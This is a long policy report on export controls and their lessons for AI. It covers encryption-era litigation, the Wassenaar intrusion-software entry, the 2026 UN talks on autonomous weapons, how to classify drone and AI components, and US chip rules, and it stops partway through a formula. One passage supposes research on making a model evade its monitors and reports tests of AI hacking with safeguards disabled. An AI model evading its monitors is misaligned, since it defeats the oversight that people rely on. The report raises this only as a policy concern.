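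A better test of the regime would examine the sales that partners refused. Partners are supposed to report these refusals to one another, but the exchanges are confidential, so researchers who can count exported drones have no comparable record of refused sales. The reporting itself is also incomplete. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that 65 percent of members were not reporting denials on time, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* describes slow or missing reports as a continuing problem.

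## 1991 to 2017: what happened when export controls reached encryption and security research

Missile and drone rules apply mainly to machines, which are slow and expensive to copy. Governments have also tried to license exports of software and research findings, first with encryption and later with tools for breaking into computers. The long public record of both attempts is the best available evidence of how controls on AI research might work.

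### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. CoCom treated encryption as a munition, and until late 1996 the United States kept most of it on its Munitions List, alongside tanks and body armour. The State Department issued export licences with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the State Department generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys.

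A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an eavesdropper can try them one by one. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion values, few enough for a well-equipped agency to search. The 56-bit key of the Data Encryption Standard, then the US government's standard for unclassified data, takes 65,536 times as long to search as a 40-bit key, and a 128-bit key takes about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long. Foreign customers could therefore buy American products whose encryption the NSA could presumably break.

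The controls reached far into research. The Commerce Department took over export controls on non-military encryption in December 1996, but it excluded encryption software from its usual exemptions for published software, the results of fundamental research and products already available abroad. *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, a 1999 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, also notes that posting code on a website open to foreigners counted as an export. Under the earlier State Department rules, according to the Congressional Research Service, researchers who discussed advanced cryptography without a licence at an American conference with foreigners present could face severe penalties. American companies needed a licence before their foreign employees could work on encryption.

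### How the code spread

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which prints source code for encryption algorithms. The department replied that it did not control the book's export. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department classed the disk as a defence article. He sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the judge held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what belongs on the Munitions List. The judge also rejected Karn's free-speech claim, reasoning that the restriction applied regardless of the ideas in the code.

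Activists used the distinction between paper and disk to get round the controls. Philip Zimmermann released the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. When it spread abroad, US customs officials investigated him for three years, closing the case in January 1996 without an indictment. Zimmermann reasoned that it would be politically difficult for the government to ban a book that anyone might find in a library, so he arranged to print the source code for readers to scan.

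In 1997 activists took a new version of PGP to Norway as 12 printed volumes, containing 6,000 pages of code, and scanned them back into electronic form, as the Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported. By mid-August the code was on a University of Oslo website. The scanned copy was arguably lawful, but foreigners could already download the code. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* reported that it had appeared earlier on a Dutch site, without any claim that the export was legal.

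Foreign companies were also writing their own encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. It found that at least 167 used strong algorithms and that their average quality was comparable to that of American products. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group, paid for part of the survey, and the number of products is weak evidence of how many people used them.

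Other evidence in the same survey suggests that the controls did affect the mass market. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American companies still dominated world software sales, and that the controls may have discouraged them from improving the security of general-purpose products. A German company, Brokat, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and won half of the European internet banking market. Large companies obeyed the rules, so many ordinary customers abroad got weaker encryption unless they were willing to download PGP. It is unclear whether the intelligence gained was worth the lost sales, because the NSA does not publish the intelligence it gathers.

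### Code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the rules controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short fixed-length output that is very hard to reverse. He thought the distinction was absurd because a programmer could easily turn one into the other, and he wrote a small program called Snuffle to show how. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the program, a paper about it and a set of instructions in English. It dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, after he sued.

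On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, a form of censorship that American courts rarely accept. Officials had "boundless discretion", because they could refuse any export they considered inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the limit lapsed if they referred the case to the President. The applicant could not appeal to a court.

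The government argued that it was regulating source code's ability to control a computer, not the ideas in the code. The majority replied that speech keeps its protection even when it has some functionality, but stressed that its holding was narrow. The judges wrote that much software is not expressive, and they took no position on compiled object code. Judge Nelson dissented, reasoning that most people who export encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it. He thought Bernstein might still win a claim limited to his own academic work.

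The court withdrew this ruling when it agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, though people often cite the ruling as having settled that code is speech. The government changed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein challenged the new rules until 2003, when a district judge held that he lacked standing to sue.

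The Sixth Circuit's ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) did survive. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence, although he could freely export a printed book chapter containing encryption code. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the regulation will reduce them in a direct and material way. The judges did not decide whether the encryption rules met this test, and sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new regulations.

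### How the United States loosened the rules

American policy had begun to change well before these rulings. The table draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's account.

| Date | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| Before late 1996 | Generally 40-bit keys |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit keys, if the maker promised a key-recovery system within two years; any length with key recovery |
| 1998 | 56-bit keys to almost all countries after one review; longer keys for insurers, health bodies, subsidiaries and some others |
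| January 2000 | Any key length to non-government buyers, usually after a review; retail products to governments too |
| June 2002 | Mass-market products above 64 bits to most countries without a licence, after a 30-day review |

Under key recovery, a third party kept a spare key that the police could obtain. The Clinton administration offered easier exports in return for this access, but an official advisory committee reported in 1998 that the policy had damaged trust in American products. Foreign governments and local security firms were telling customers that all American products had a back door. By then the administration was already dropping the key recovery condition.

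*Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), resolved much of the conflict with researchers. Anyone could post open-source encryption code online without review if they emailed the agency its address or a copy by the time of posting. They did not have to screen downloads. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) adds that companies no longer needed licences for foreign employees to work on encryption in the United States. Controls still applied to many sales to foreign governments and to seven states that Washington listed as sponsors of terrorism.

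William Daley, the commerce secretary, said the government was adjusting its rules to "marketplace realities". The timing supports his explanation, since the government began loosening the rules in 1996, three years before the Ninth Circuit ruled. The lawsuits probably mattered more for the treatment of open-source code, where no company stood to gain a large sale.

International coordination did little to save the controls, and the major exporters' rules converged as they competed to loosen them. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption with keys above 64 bits, which their common rules had previously exempted. In January 2000 the United States allowed exports of retail products of any key length after a technical review. In the same regulation it promised to protect its exporters if the European Union freed encryption trade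 among its members and other chosen countries. That October it eased exports to 23 countries, including the EU members.

### The fundamental research policy and company laboratories

The encryption rules were an exception to an American policy that President Reagan had set out in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research, both basic and applied, should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government should classify it, and otherwise researchers should be free to publish.

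The directive makes an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. statutes", which include export control law, so unclassified academic work on encryption could still need a licence. An agency can therefore use regulation to exclude one field from a president's general policy of open research.

Company laboratories have less protection. The directive's promise applies to federally funded research, and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work, whose results companies ordinarily keep secret. A private AI laboratory must instead rely on the export regulations' exemption for work it intends to publish. If it publishes a paper on a training method but keeps the code and failed experiments secret, the exemption covers only the paper.

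Classification, the tool the directive prefers, is also poorly suited to private AI research. Under the executive order on classified information, officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Export control is one of the few ways they can restrict what a company has discovered with its own money.

### The intrusion-software entry of 2013

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to its dual-use list. Human rights campaigners had pressed for controls on companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. Negotiators told Just Security, an American law and policy website, that they meant to control large commercial surveillance systems, not exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

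*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items" ...* (Bratus, Locasto and Shubina, 2014) explains that the entry works in two steps. It first defines intrusion software as software "specially designed or modified" either to escape "monitoring tools" or to defeat "protective countermeasures". The software must also extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that the program executes instructions from outside. The entry then controls the products and knowledge around intrusion software, but not the software itself. Two phrases in this second step caused most of the harm.

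One phrase covered products for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with, intrusion software". Spyware companies sell such products, but defenders need them too. To find weak points in a client's network, testers use programs that generate and deliver exploits, and a team that has captured malware may write a program to communicate with it.

The other phrase, which the Internet Governance Project quotes, was "technology" for the "development" of "intrusion software". Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a web browser made in Germany. To show that the flaw is serious, she writes an exploit that breaks out of the browser's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain hostile code. The exploit meets the definition of intrusion software. The entry does not control the exploit itself, but her explanation of how to build it is technology for its development, so emailing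 the explanation to the browser's maker is a controlled export.

Because published information was exempt, a researcher could post an explanation of a flaw publicly without a licence, but criminals could then use it before the maker repaired the flaw. Responsible researchers tell the maker privately and publish later, so the controls required a licence only for the safer approach.

Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports that officials involved in the drafting never intended to catch legitimate research tools and had tried to exclude them. The campaign group supported limits on surveillance exports but was still worried about the technology entry. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, attributed the problem to defining a type of software by its technical capability alone, regardless of its use. That method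 suits missiles, because a missile's range limits what it can do, but an exploit that proves a flaw can contain the same code as one that spies on a dissident.

### The American draft and the repair of 2017

The United States had helped agree the entry but had not put it into its own rules. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed a regulation that used the Wassenaar wording. It would have required a licence for every destination but Canada, with very few exceptions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*. A security company with engineers in Boston and London would have needed a licence to pass notes on an exploit between its own offices.

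Security companies and researchers objected strongly. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, wrote in a formal comment that the language was overbroad and vague and would directly affect his research. He added that the agency's published answers to questions had not fixed either problem. The blog RCE Security described a student who could not publish his dissertation in full because the Wassenaar definitions were unclear. Full publication should have been exempt, so the harm in his case came mainly from uncertainty about the rule. Most of the recorded harm is either of this kind or a prediction about the effects of the American draft. Public accounts contain few examples of a government refusing a researcher a licence.

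BIS never put the draft into force. American officials went back to the Wassenaar Arrangement to change the common text, which required every member's agreement. In December 2017 they obtained exemptions for security research and information sharing, as Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* describes. The technology controls no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". These terms cover exchanges with the people or organisations responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack. The members also changed "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control", which more closely describes what a spyware operator does.

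The researcher in Boston can now email her unpublished explanation to the browser's maker without a licence. The exemption probably does not cover sending it to a colleague in Brazil who studies sandboxes but has no part in fixing this one. It depends on the purpose of the exchange and the type of recipient, so other private exchanges between researchers remain controlled.

Correcting a few words took four years, even though the drafters agreed they had never meant the words to cover researchers. The United States did not adopt the revised entry until a rule of October 2021. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) compare the dispute with earlier attempts to control technology and find that rigorously defining a cyber weapon remains difficult.

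AI adds to that difficulty. A general-purpose model that can write exploits probably falls outside the entry because it was not specially designed to do so, while a much weaker model that a security team trains to attack its own network may fall inside.

### How far AI resembles encryption

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) draws the usual lesson from encryption, that export controls work poorly on software that people can copy at almost no cost. It argues that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, raise the same problem. The methods behind AI have also spread as cryptography did, through academic papers and open-source code, and experts can take what they know to another country. Requiring a licence will not bring back an algorithm that has been published or a file that thousands of people have already copied.

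But strong encryption was cheap to make. Snuffle's source code fills fewer than four printed pages, and small companies in dozens of countries could write products as good as the best American ones. By contrast, Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of leading AI models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, or 8 to 43 over three years. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for such models. A government can restrict the sale of scarce chips, whereas it could never restrict the ordinary computers that ran PGP in the same way.

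The best weights are also still secret. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how British and American government testers compared its hacking ability with that of leading closed models. In one test, the models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in a browser component. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. Another test used a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to control fully. The leading American models got through an average of 28.5 steps, and Kimi K3 through 17. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. Even so, secrecy protected a real advantage, whereas foreign encryption products in 1999 were already about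 as good as American ones.

Delay also matters more in AI. A foreign bank that obtained a sound program with 128-bit keys in 1997 had protection that would last for decades, and later American products could add little. A copied AI model falls behind as newer ones appear, so controls that hold a competitor back by a year may matter even if the technology eventually spreads. Many people use leading models as an online service, which keeps the weights on the developer's computers. When the United States required export licences for two AI models in June 2026, it could act through a single company. That approach would not have worked for PGP, which no single company controlled.

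The speech rulings would probably protect AI papers and training code better than model weights. *Junger* protected source code because programmers read it to learn from one another, and nobody reads trillions of learned numbers that way. Researchers study weights with software, though, so a court might still find some expression in sharing them. The government would also have stronger evidence of harm than it had against Bernstein if it could show that a model produces working attacks. These arguments depend on the US Constitution, and researchers in other countries might have no equivalent protection.

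The failure of encryption controls is therefore good evidence against licensing published AI research, but weak evidence against controls on chips or closed weights. For safety research that is too dangerous to publish, the intrusion-software entry is the closer precedent. Someone who discovers how to make a model evade its monitors has to tell the developer, and perhaps other laboratories with similar models, before telling the public. The Wassenaar lists have no entry for such findings as a class. If governments wrote one for "technology" for the "development" of dangerous AI behaviour, it would cover these private warnings, just as the 2013 wording covered reports of browser flaws. Correcting that wording took four years, which would be slow by the standards of AI. According to British government figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, in 18 months the best public models went from almost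 no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it.

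## 2013 to 2026: UN talks on autonomous weapons and the export status of their AI components

The 2013 intrusion-software entry caused trouble because its drafters defined the software by what it could do. An export standard for autonomous weapons also needs a definition, and states have looked for one mainly in Geneva, in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

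The parties held informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) from 2014 to 2016. They then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. The group's eleven guiding principles of 2019 addressed exports only briefly. Under them, states that develop or acquire new weapons of this kind should consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorists getting them, and policy measures should not hamper access to peaceful uses of the technology.

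In 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The last phrase left open whether the result would become a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, produced a draft that delegates revised until September 2026.

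### Defining an autonomous weapon

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still found no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems in international use. The US military has its own definition, based on the operator's role rather than on how advanced the weapon is. The UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS, kept changing its wording. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the November 2024 version, the group's *Rolling text* (2025) gives the December 2024 version, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the final one.

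| Version | How the parts belong together | What happens without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| US military directive | A weapon system | Selecting and engaging targets, once activated |
| Expert group, November 2024 | An "integrated combination" of weapons and components | Identifying or selecting a target, or both, and engaging it |
| Expert group, December 2025 | A "functionally integrated combination" | Identifying, selecting and engaging a target |
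| Expert group, September 2026 | A combination "operating together" | The same three tasks, if the system is capable of them in a way that results in loss of life |

Since December 2025, a system has had to perform all three tasks to count as an autonomous weapon. A program that only recognises targets therefore doesn't qualify, though it may be a component of a system that does.

The final wording is looser about which components belong to a system. Aurel Sari, who wrote the EJIL: Talk! analysis, gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The station was not "functionally integrated" with the battery, because the battery can fire without the data. Components that merely operate together can form a much looser network, in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a separate machine fires, and these roles may change with the circumstances.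 The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this.

A company has to classify a sensor before exporting it. If the sensor becomes part of a weapon only when the buyer connects it to other machines, neither the company nor a licensing officer can determine in advance whether it will be used that way.

The definition also conflicts with the logic of export control. Shortly before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. Under the "specially designed" test, by contrast, officials look at the purpose or special properties that a developer gave a product.

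A purpose test gives a maker a reason to describe an autonomous weapon as a surveillance aid. A capability test applied to components would cover the cameras, radios and general vision models that civilians use every day, because all of them could be used in a weapon. A government that copied the UN definition into its control list would repeat the mistake of 2013 unless it limited the definition to complete weapons.

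The chair also said that officers choose the targets themselves when they order an attack on a particular enemy formation. The machine selects the targets if officers name only a class, such as tanks, and leave it to decide which objects in that class to attack. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it seems to cover a drone capable of selecting targets this way even if its buyer plans to use it only against formations that officers pick out.

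### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Many states favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The December 2025 draft followed this approach and prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires.

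Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful, with conditions. Commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. It should also have a means of timely deactivation or a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

Export rules could follow the same division, with refusals for the first tier and conditional licences for the second. A licensing officer could check some of the conditions, such as whether a drone has a shut-off or a geographical limit. It is harder to check which tier a drone belongs to, because that depends partly on "the circumstances of their use", and the same drone might be lawful over open sea but unlawful over a town.

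### The clause on transfers

The December draft included one provision on exports. States would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with the law of war. They could still keep or transfer the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures, and would destroy those weapons afterwards.

On 3 September 2026, the day before the talks ended, in den Bosch removed a paragraph that was almost certainly this one. Austria said the deleted text dealt with manufacturing and other issues, and Chile described it as a ban on making weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained the removal by saying that some delegations would not accept "shall", which they considered treaty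 language, while "should" risked weakening obligations states already had.

Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted or criticised the deletion but were willing to keep working from the revised text. Armenia wanted wording on responsible transfers and on diversion, in which weapons reach someone other than the approved user. India had also raised diversion. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, India suggested that delegates work on it, since nobody had objected, but acknowledged that little time remained.

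The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch presented the report the following week and covered the definition, the law of war, human control, risk mitigation and accountability. He did not mention transfers or diversion. Turkey, the leading seller of armed drones in recent years, had joined the consensus on the understanding that states would not have to share source code or training data. It also said the report should not be the basis for a treaty.

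The deletion had little legal effect because the whole report is non-binding. The chair attributed it to the choice of verb, not to any principle against restricting transfers, which left room for the clause to return in later negotiations.

### The General Assembly vote and the review conference

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution in the UN General Assembly, which does not require consensus. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, treats the vote as evidence of wide support for international controls on AI weapons. Such resolutions are recommendations and create no export duties.

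The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had said that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that the existing law of war was enough.

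In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes the last night of drafting. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

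Under the mandate that states approved on 21 November, the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and leave open whether it should be binding until the drafting is done. The mandate does not exclude a clause on transfers. But the talks are unlikely to produce a binding definition before the end of 2028, and a single party can block one altogether. Any government could put the 2026 definition into its own export law sooner, since the report does not affect national licensing.

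### What the Arms Trade Treaty covers

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 already has binding rules on exports to buyers who might misuse weapons. A party must refuse a transfer that would violate a UN arms embargo or its other treaty obligations. It must also refuse if it knows the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.

If none of these prohibitions applies, the exporting state assesses whether the arms would undermine peace and security. It also assesses whether someone could use them to commit or assist a serious violation of the law of war or human rights law, an act of terrorism or transnational organised crime. It then looks for ways to reduce these risks, such as safeguards agreed with the buyer's government, and must refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains. The treaty does not define "overriding". The state must separately try to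 prevent diversion.

The Arms Trade Treaty does not mention autonomy. It covers eight categories of conventional arms: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. A weapon's category depends on its construction and armament, so an uncrewed tank still counts as a battle tank, and a large armed drone would normally count as a combat aircraft.

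The Arms Trade Treaty requires parties to cover missiles only if their range is at least 25 km, so a party may be able to leave out a loitering munition with a shorter range. The treaty's export tests apply to parts only if the exporter sends them in a form that makes it possible to assemble a complete weapon. The treaty has no provision on software or technology, so it probably doesn't cover target-recognition weights sent over the internet, even if it covers the drone that will run them.

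Under the Arms Trade Treaty, an exporter mainly considers what the buyer is likely to do. The deleted UN clause would also have prohibited supplying any weapon that nobody could use lawfully, even to a buyer with a perfect record, except for training and countermeasures. Kolja Brockmann finds in his SIPRI analysis of AI and export controls that states have still not agreed which military uses of AI carry overriding risks.

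Russia, the United States, India, Turkey and Israel are all large exporters outside the treaty. The United States told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to ratify, India never signed, and Turkey and Israel signed without ratifying. China joined in 2020, but it made only about a quarter of the armed-drone sales in the three-country count described earlier.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Its ten measures include legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, staff training, rigorous testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. They concern how a state develops, deploys and uses its own military AI, and none of them covers exports. A government could endorse the declaration and still sell untested weapons abroad. It could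 also make the ten measures a condition of sale, but the declaration does not commit it to do so.

### Classifying the parts of an AI system

None of these agreements determines whether a company needs a licence to export an AI component. That still depends on whether the component is "specially designed or modified" software or "required" technology for something on a control list. A model that recognises vehicles from the air can illustrate how Brockmann looks for signs of purpose at each stage.

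Developers first set goals. A specification for finding armoured vehicles under camouflage is good evidence of a military purpose. Developers then gather and prepare data. Raw photographs of a road reveal little, but labelling every vehicle by type and adding artificial smoke makes the purpose much clearer. Next, they choose a learning method and the classifiers, which are algorithms that sort inputs into categories. Categories such as "rocket launcher" and "fuel truck" suggest a use. Finally, training adjusts the weights, which combine the effects of all the earlier choices.

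Brockmann notes an exception for methods that learn from large unlabelled data sets. This matters because many general vision models learn mainly this way, and a developer can adapt one to a special task with a small labelled set. The adapted model then gets most of its ability from the initial training, which shows no sign of military purpose, while the evidence of such a purpose comes mostly from the adaptation.

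The words "or modified" partly solve this, since an adapted model can be controlled software even if the original is not. But a seller could send the general model and the labelled images separately and let the buyer adapt the model, which would leave only the images to control.

Brockmann also proposes using these signs to judge whether a model gives a system an ability that someone could easily misuse, for example to violate the law of war. That would help an official decide whether to grant a licence, but it is a poor guide to whether the exporter needs one, because neither legal test refers to misuse. He accepts that the method has limits and cannot replace the traditional assessment of an item.

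### A drone package, item by item

Suppose a Spanish company sells a drone package to an army outside the European Union, in a country under no arms embargo. The airframe is an unarmed civilian design that can fly for 90 minutes beyond its operator's sight. The company has trained an AI model to find armoured vehicles from the air, and the army plans to add its own munitions. Spain applies the European dual-use list and, through national law, a munitions list that largely matches Wassenaar's.

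| Item | Is a licence likely? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Yes | Its endurance meets the dual-use threshold |
| Autopilot | Yes, if the company wrote or adapted the software for this drone | The dual-use list covers software specially designed or modified to operate a listed drone |
| Target-recognition weights | Yes | The company trained them for a military function |
| Labelled images | Probably, if the company prepared them for this task and has not published them | They are technical data for building the recognition system |
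| Open-source training algorithm | No | It is public and has too many other uses |
| Published paper | No | It is public |

The airframe would need a licence even if it carried no recognition software. If the company had specially designed the airframe for military use, it would come under the munitions list instead.

An autopilot consists of a circuit board, sensors and a program. An ordinary board may need no licence when sold separately, but high-grade gyroscopes and accelerometers have their own control-list entries. If the company installed a public autopilot program without changes, the exemption for public software would cover it. If the company made unpublished changes for the listed drone, the program could need a licence.

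The weights are the most difficult item. Like the recognition method discussed earlier, they are not "required" technology under the drone's dual-use entry, but the munitions list is a more direct way to control them. It covers software specially designed or modified to let unlisted equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment, and it also includes target-recognition equipment designed for military use. A model trained to find armoured vehicles for an army fits that description well.

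The company might object that weights are numbers and not a program. Officials could then treat the weights as technical data and consider whether they are "required" for the recognition system. The system could not recognise anything without them, so the company would probably need a licence either way.

The result could be different if the company had trained the model for traffic surveys and the army then found it useful. The weights might be just as accurate at finding military trucks, but the exporter could argue that nobody had specially designed or modified them for military use. Licensing authorities might disagree about whether to accept that argument.

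Whether the images need a licence depends on how the company obtained and prepared them. A public collection of vehicle photographs is exempt. If the company adds unpublished labels giving each tank's model, viewing angle and damage, the labelled set is not public, even though the photographs still are. The labels could then count as "required" technical data for a system on the munitions list.

The algorithm and the paper can be exported without a licence, but the exemption covers only what is already public. If one of the company's engineers teaches the army how to tune the algorithm for thermal cameras, the unpublished advice is technical assistance and may need a licence. An army that can collect its own pictures of tanks could use the public method to train a similar model without importing the company's images or weights. Export controls would then delay the army and perhaps leave it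 with a less accurate model.

Selling the items together can change the result. If the airframe could fly for only 25 minutes, it would fall below the endurance threshold, and the company might load the model weights onto it and present it as an uncontrolled drone. The Australian Government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021) says exporters should not defeat the controls by putting a controlled component in uncontrolled goods, when that component is the principal element of the goods and the buyer could feasibly remove it or use it for something else. Officials weigh quantity, value and technological know-how to decide whether the component is the principal element.

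The recognition model might well be the most valuable part of a cheap drone, and a buyer could copy it in minutes. But the rule concerns "goods (including plant)" that contain components, and it is uncertain whether a file counts as a component.

None of the six answers depends on whether the finished drone would be an autonomous weapon. The company needs the same licences whether an officer approves every shot or the drone fires by itself. But officials may consider the difference when deciding whether to grant them, because they examine the end use.

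Brockmann wants states to make such judgements more explicit. They could declare which uses of AI, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons, should trigger controls or especially strict treatment. They could also extend military end-use controls to high-risk destinations and buyers not under embargo. He also suggests official guidance on the two tests and new list entries for sensitive technologies such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would make data and models easier to classify.

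End-use controls don't require inferring a component's purpose from its contents, but they work only if the exporter knows what the buyer intends to do with it. The Spanish company knows because its customer is an army that asked for a way to find armoured vehicles. A company that offers a general vision model for download may never learn that someone has put it in a weapon.

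## 2018 to 2026: controls on AI chips, model weights and remote computing

A licensing officer often can't tell from a general vision model whether a buyer will put it in a weapon. Governments can avoid that question by restricting the chips, computing time and trained weights that developers need to build capable models. The United States has moved toward such restrictions since 2018, though it began with a much broader plan.

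### Emerging technologies and restricted algorithms

The Export Control Reform Act of August 2018 requires several US departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and missing from existing lists. The Commerce Department must then control those technologies. Before adding one, officials must consider how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect American research, and whether a control would slow the technology's spread. The State Department must also propose the technology to the relevant multilateral regime. If the regime has not listed it after three years, officials may reconsider whether the United States should keep controlling it alone.

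In November 2018 Commerce asked for public comment on 14 fields it was considering for export controls. The AI field included neural networks, reinforcement learning, computer vision and planning, and the robotics field included micro-drones and swarming. Controls that broad would have covered unpublished work in much of computer science. Companies and universities objected, and BIS never adopted a general entry for AI.

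What it did adopt, in January 2020, was a temporary entry for one kind of program. The entry covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, to analyse satellite pictures and similar data. The program had to do four things to qualify:

- let the user mark examples of an object in a graphical interface
- adjust those examples to a common scale, colour and rotation
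- train the network on them
- find the object in new images by matching rotational patterns.

Exports to every country except Canada needed a licence. The drafters avoided the mistake of the 2013 intrusion-software entry, since few researchers would need a program with all four functions. But a developer could also easily escape the control by leaving out the graphical interface or using a transformer, a newer design that is now used for many of the same tasks.

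In August 2020, two Chinese ministries added speech synthesis and "personalised information push services based on data analysis" to the catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with permission. The quoted phrase describes TikTok's recommendation algorithm. The US government was then pressing TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business, and ByteDance could no longer include the algorithm in a sale without Beijing's approval. The phrase has no technical threshold, so officials have wide discretion over what it covers.

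### Chips as the point of control

Chips are scarce and hard to copy, so they suit export control better than algorithms do. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls this a landmark in US-China relations. The rule stopped Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers, from selling their high-end AI chips there. It also restricted chip-making equipment and required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

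Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan, so the rule relies on the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to items made abroad using certain American software, technology or equipment. Almost every advanced chip meets that condition.

The main threshold uses a measure that BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

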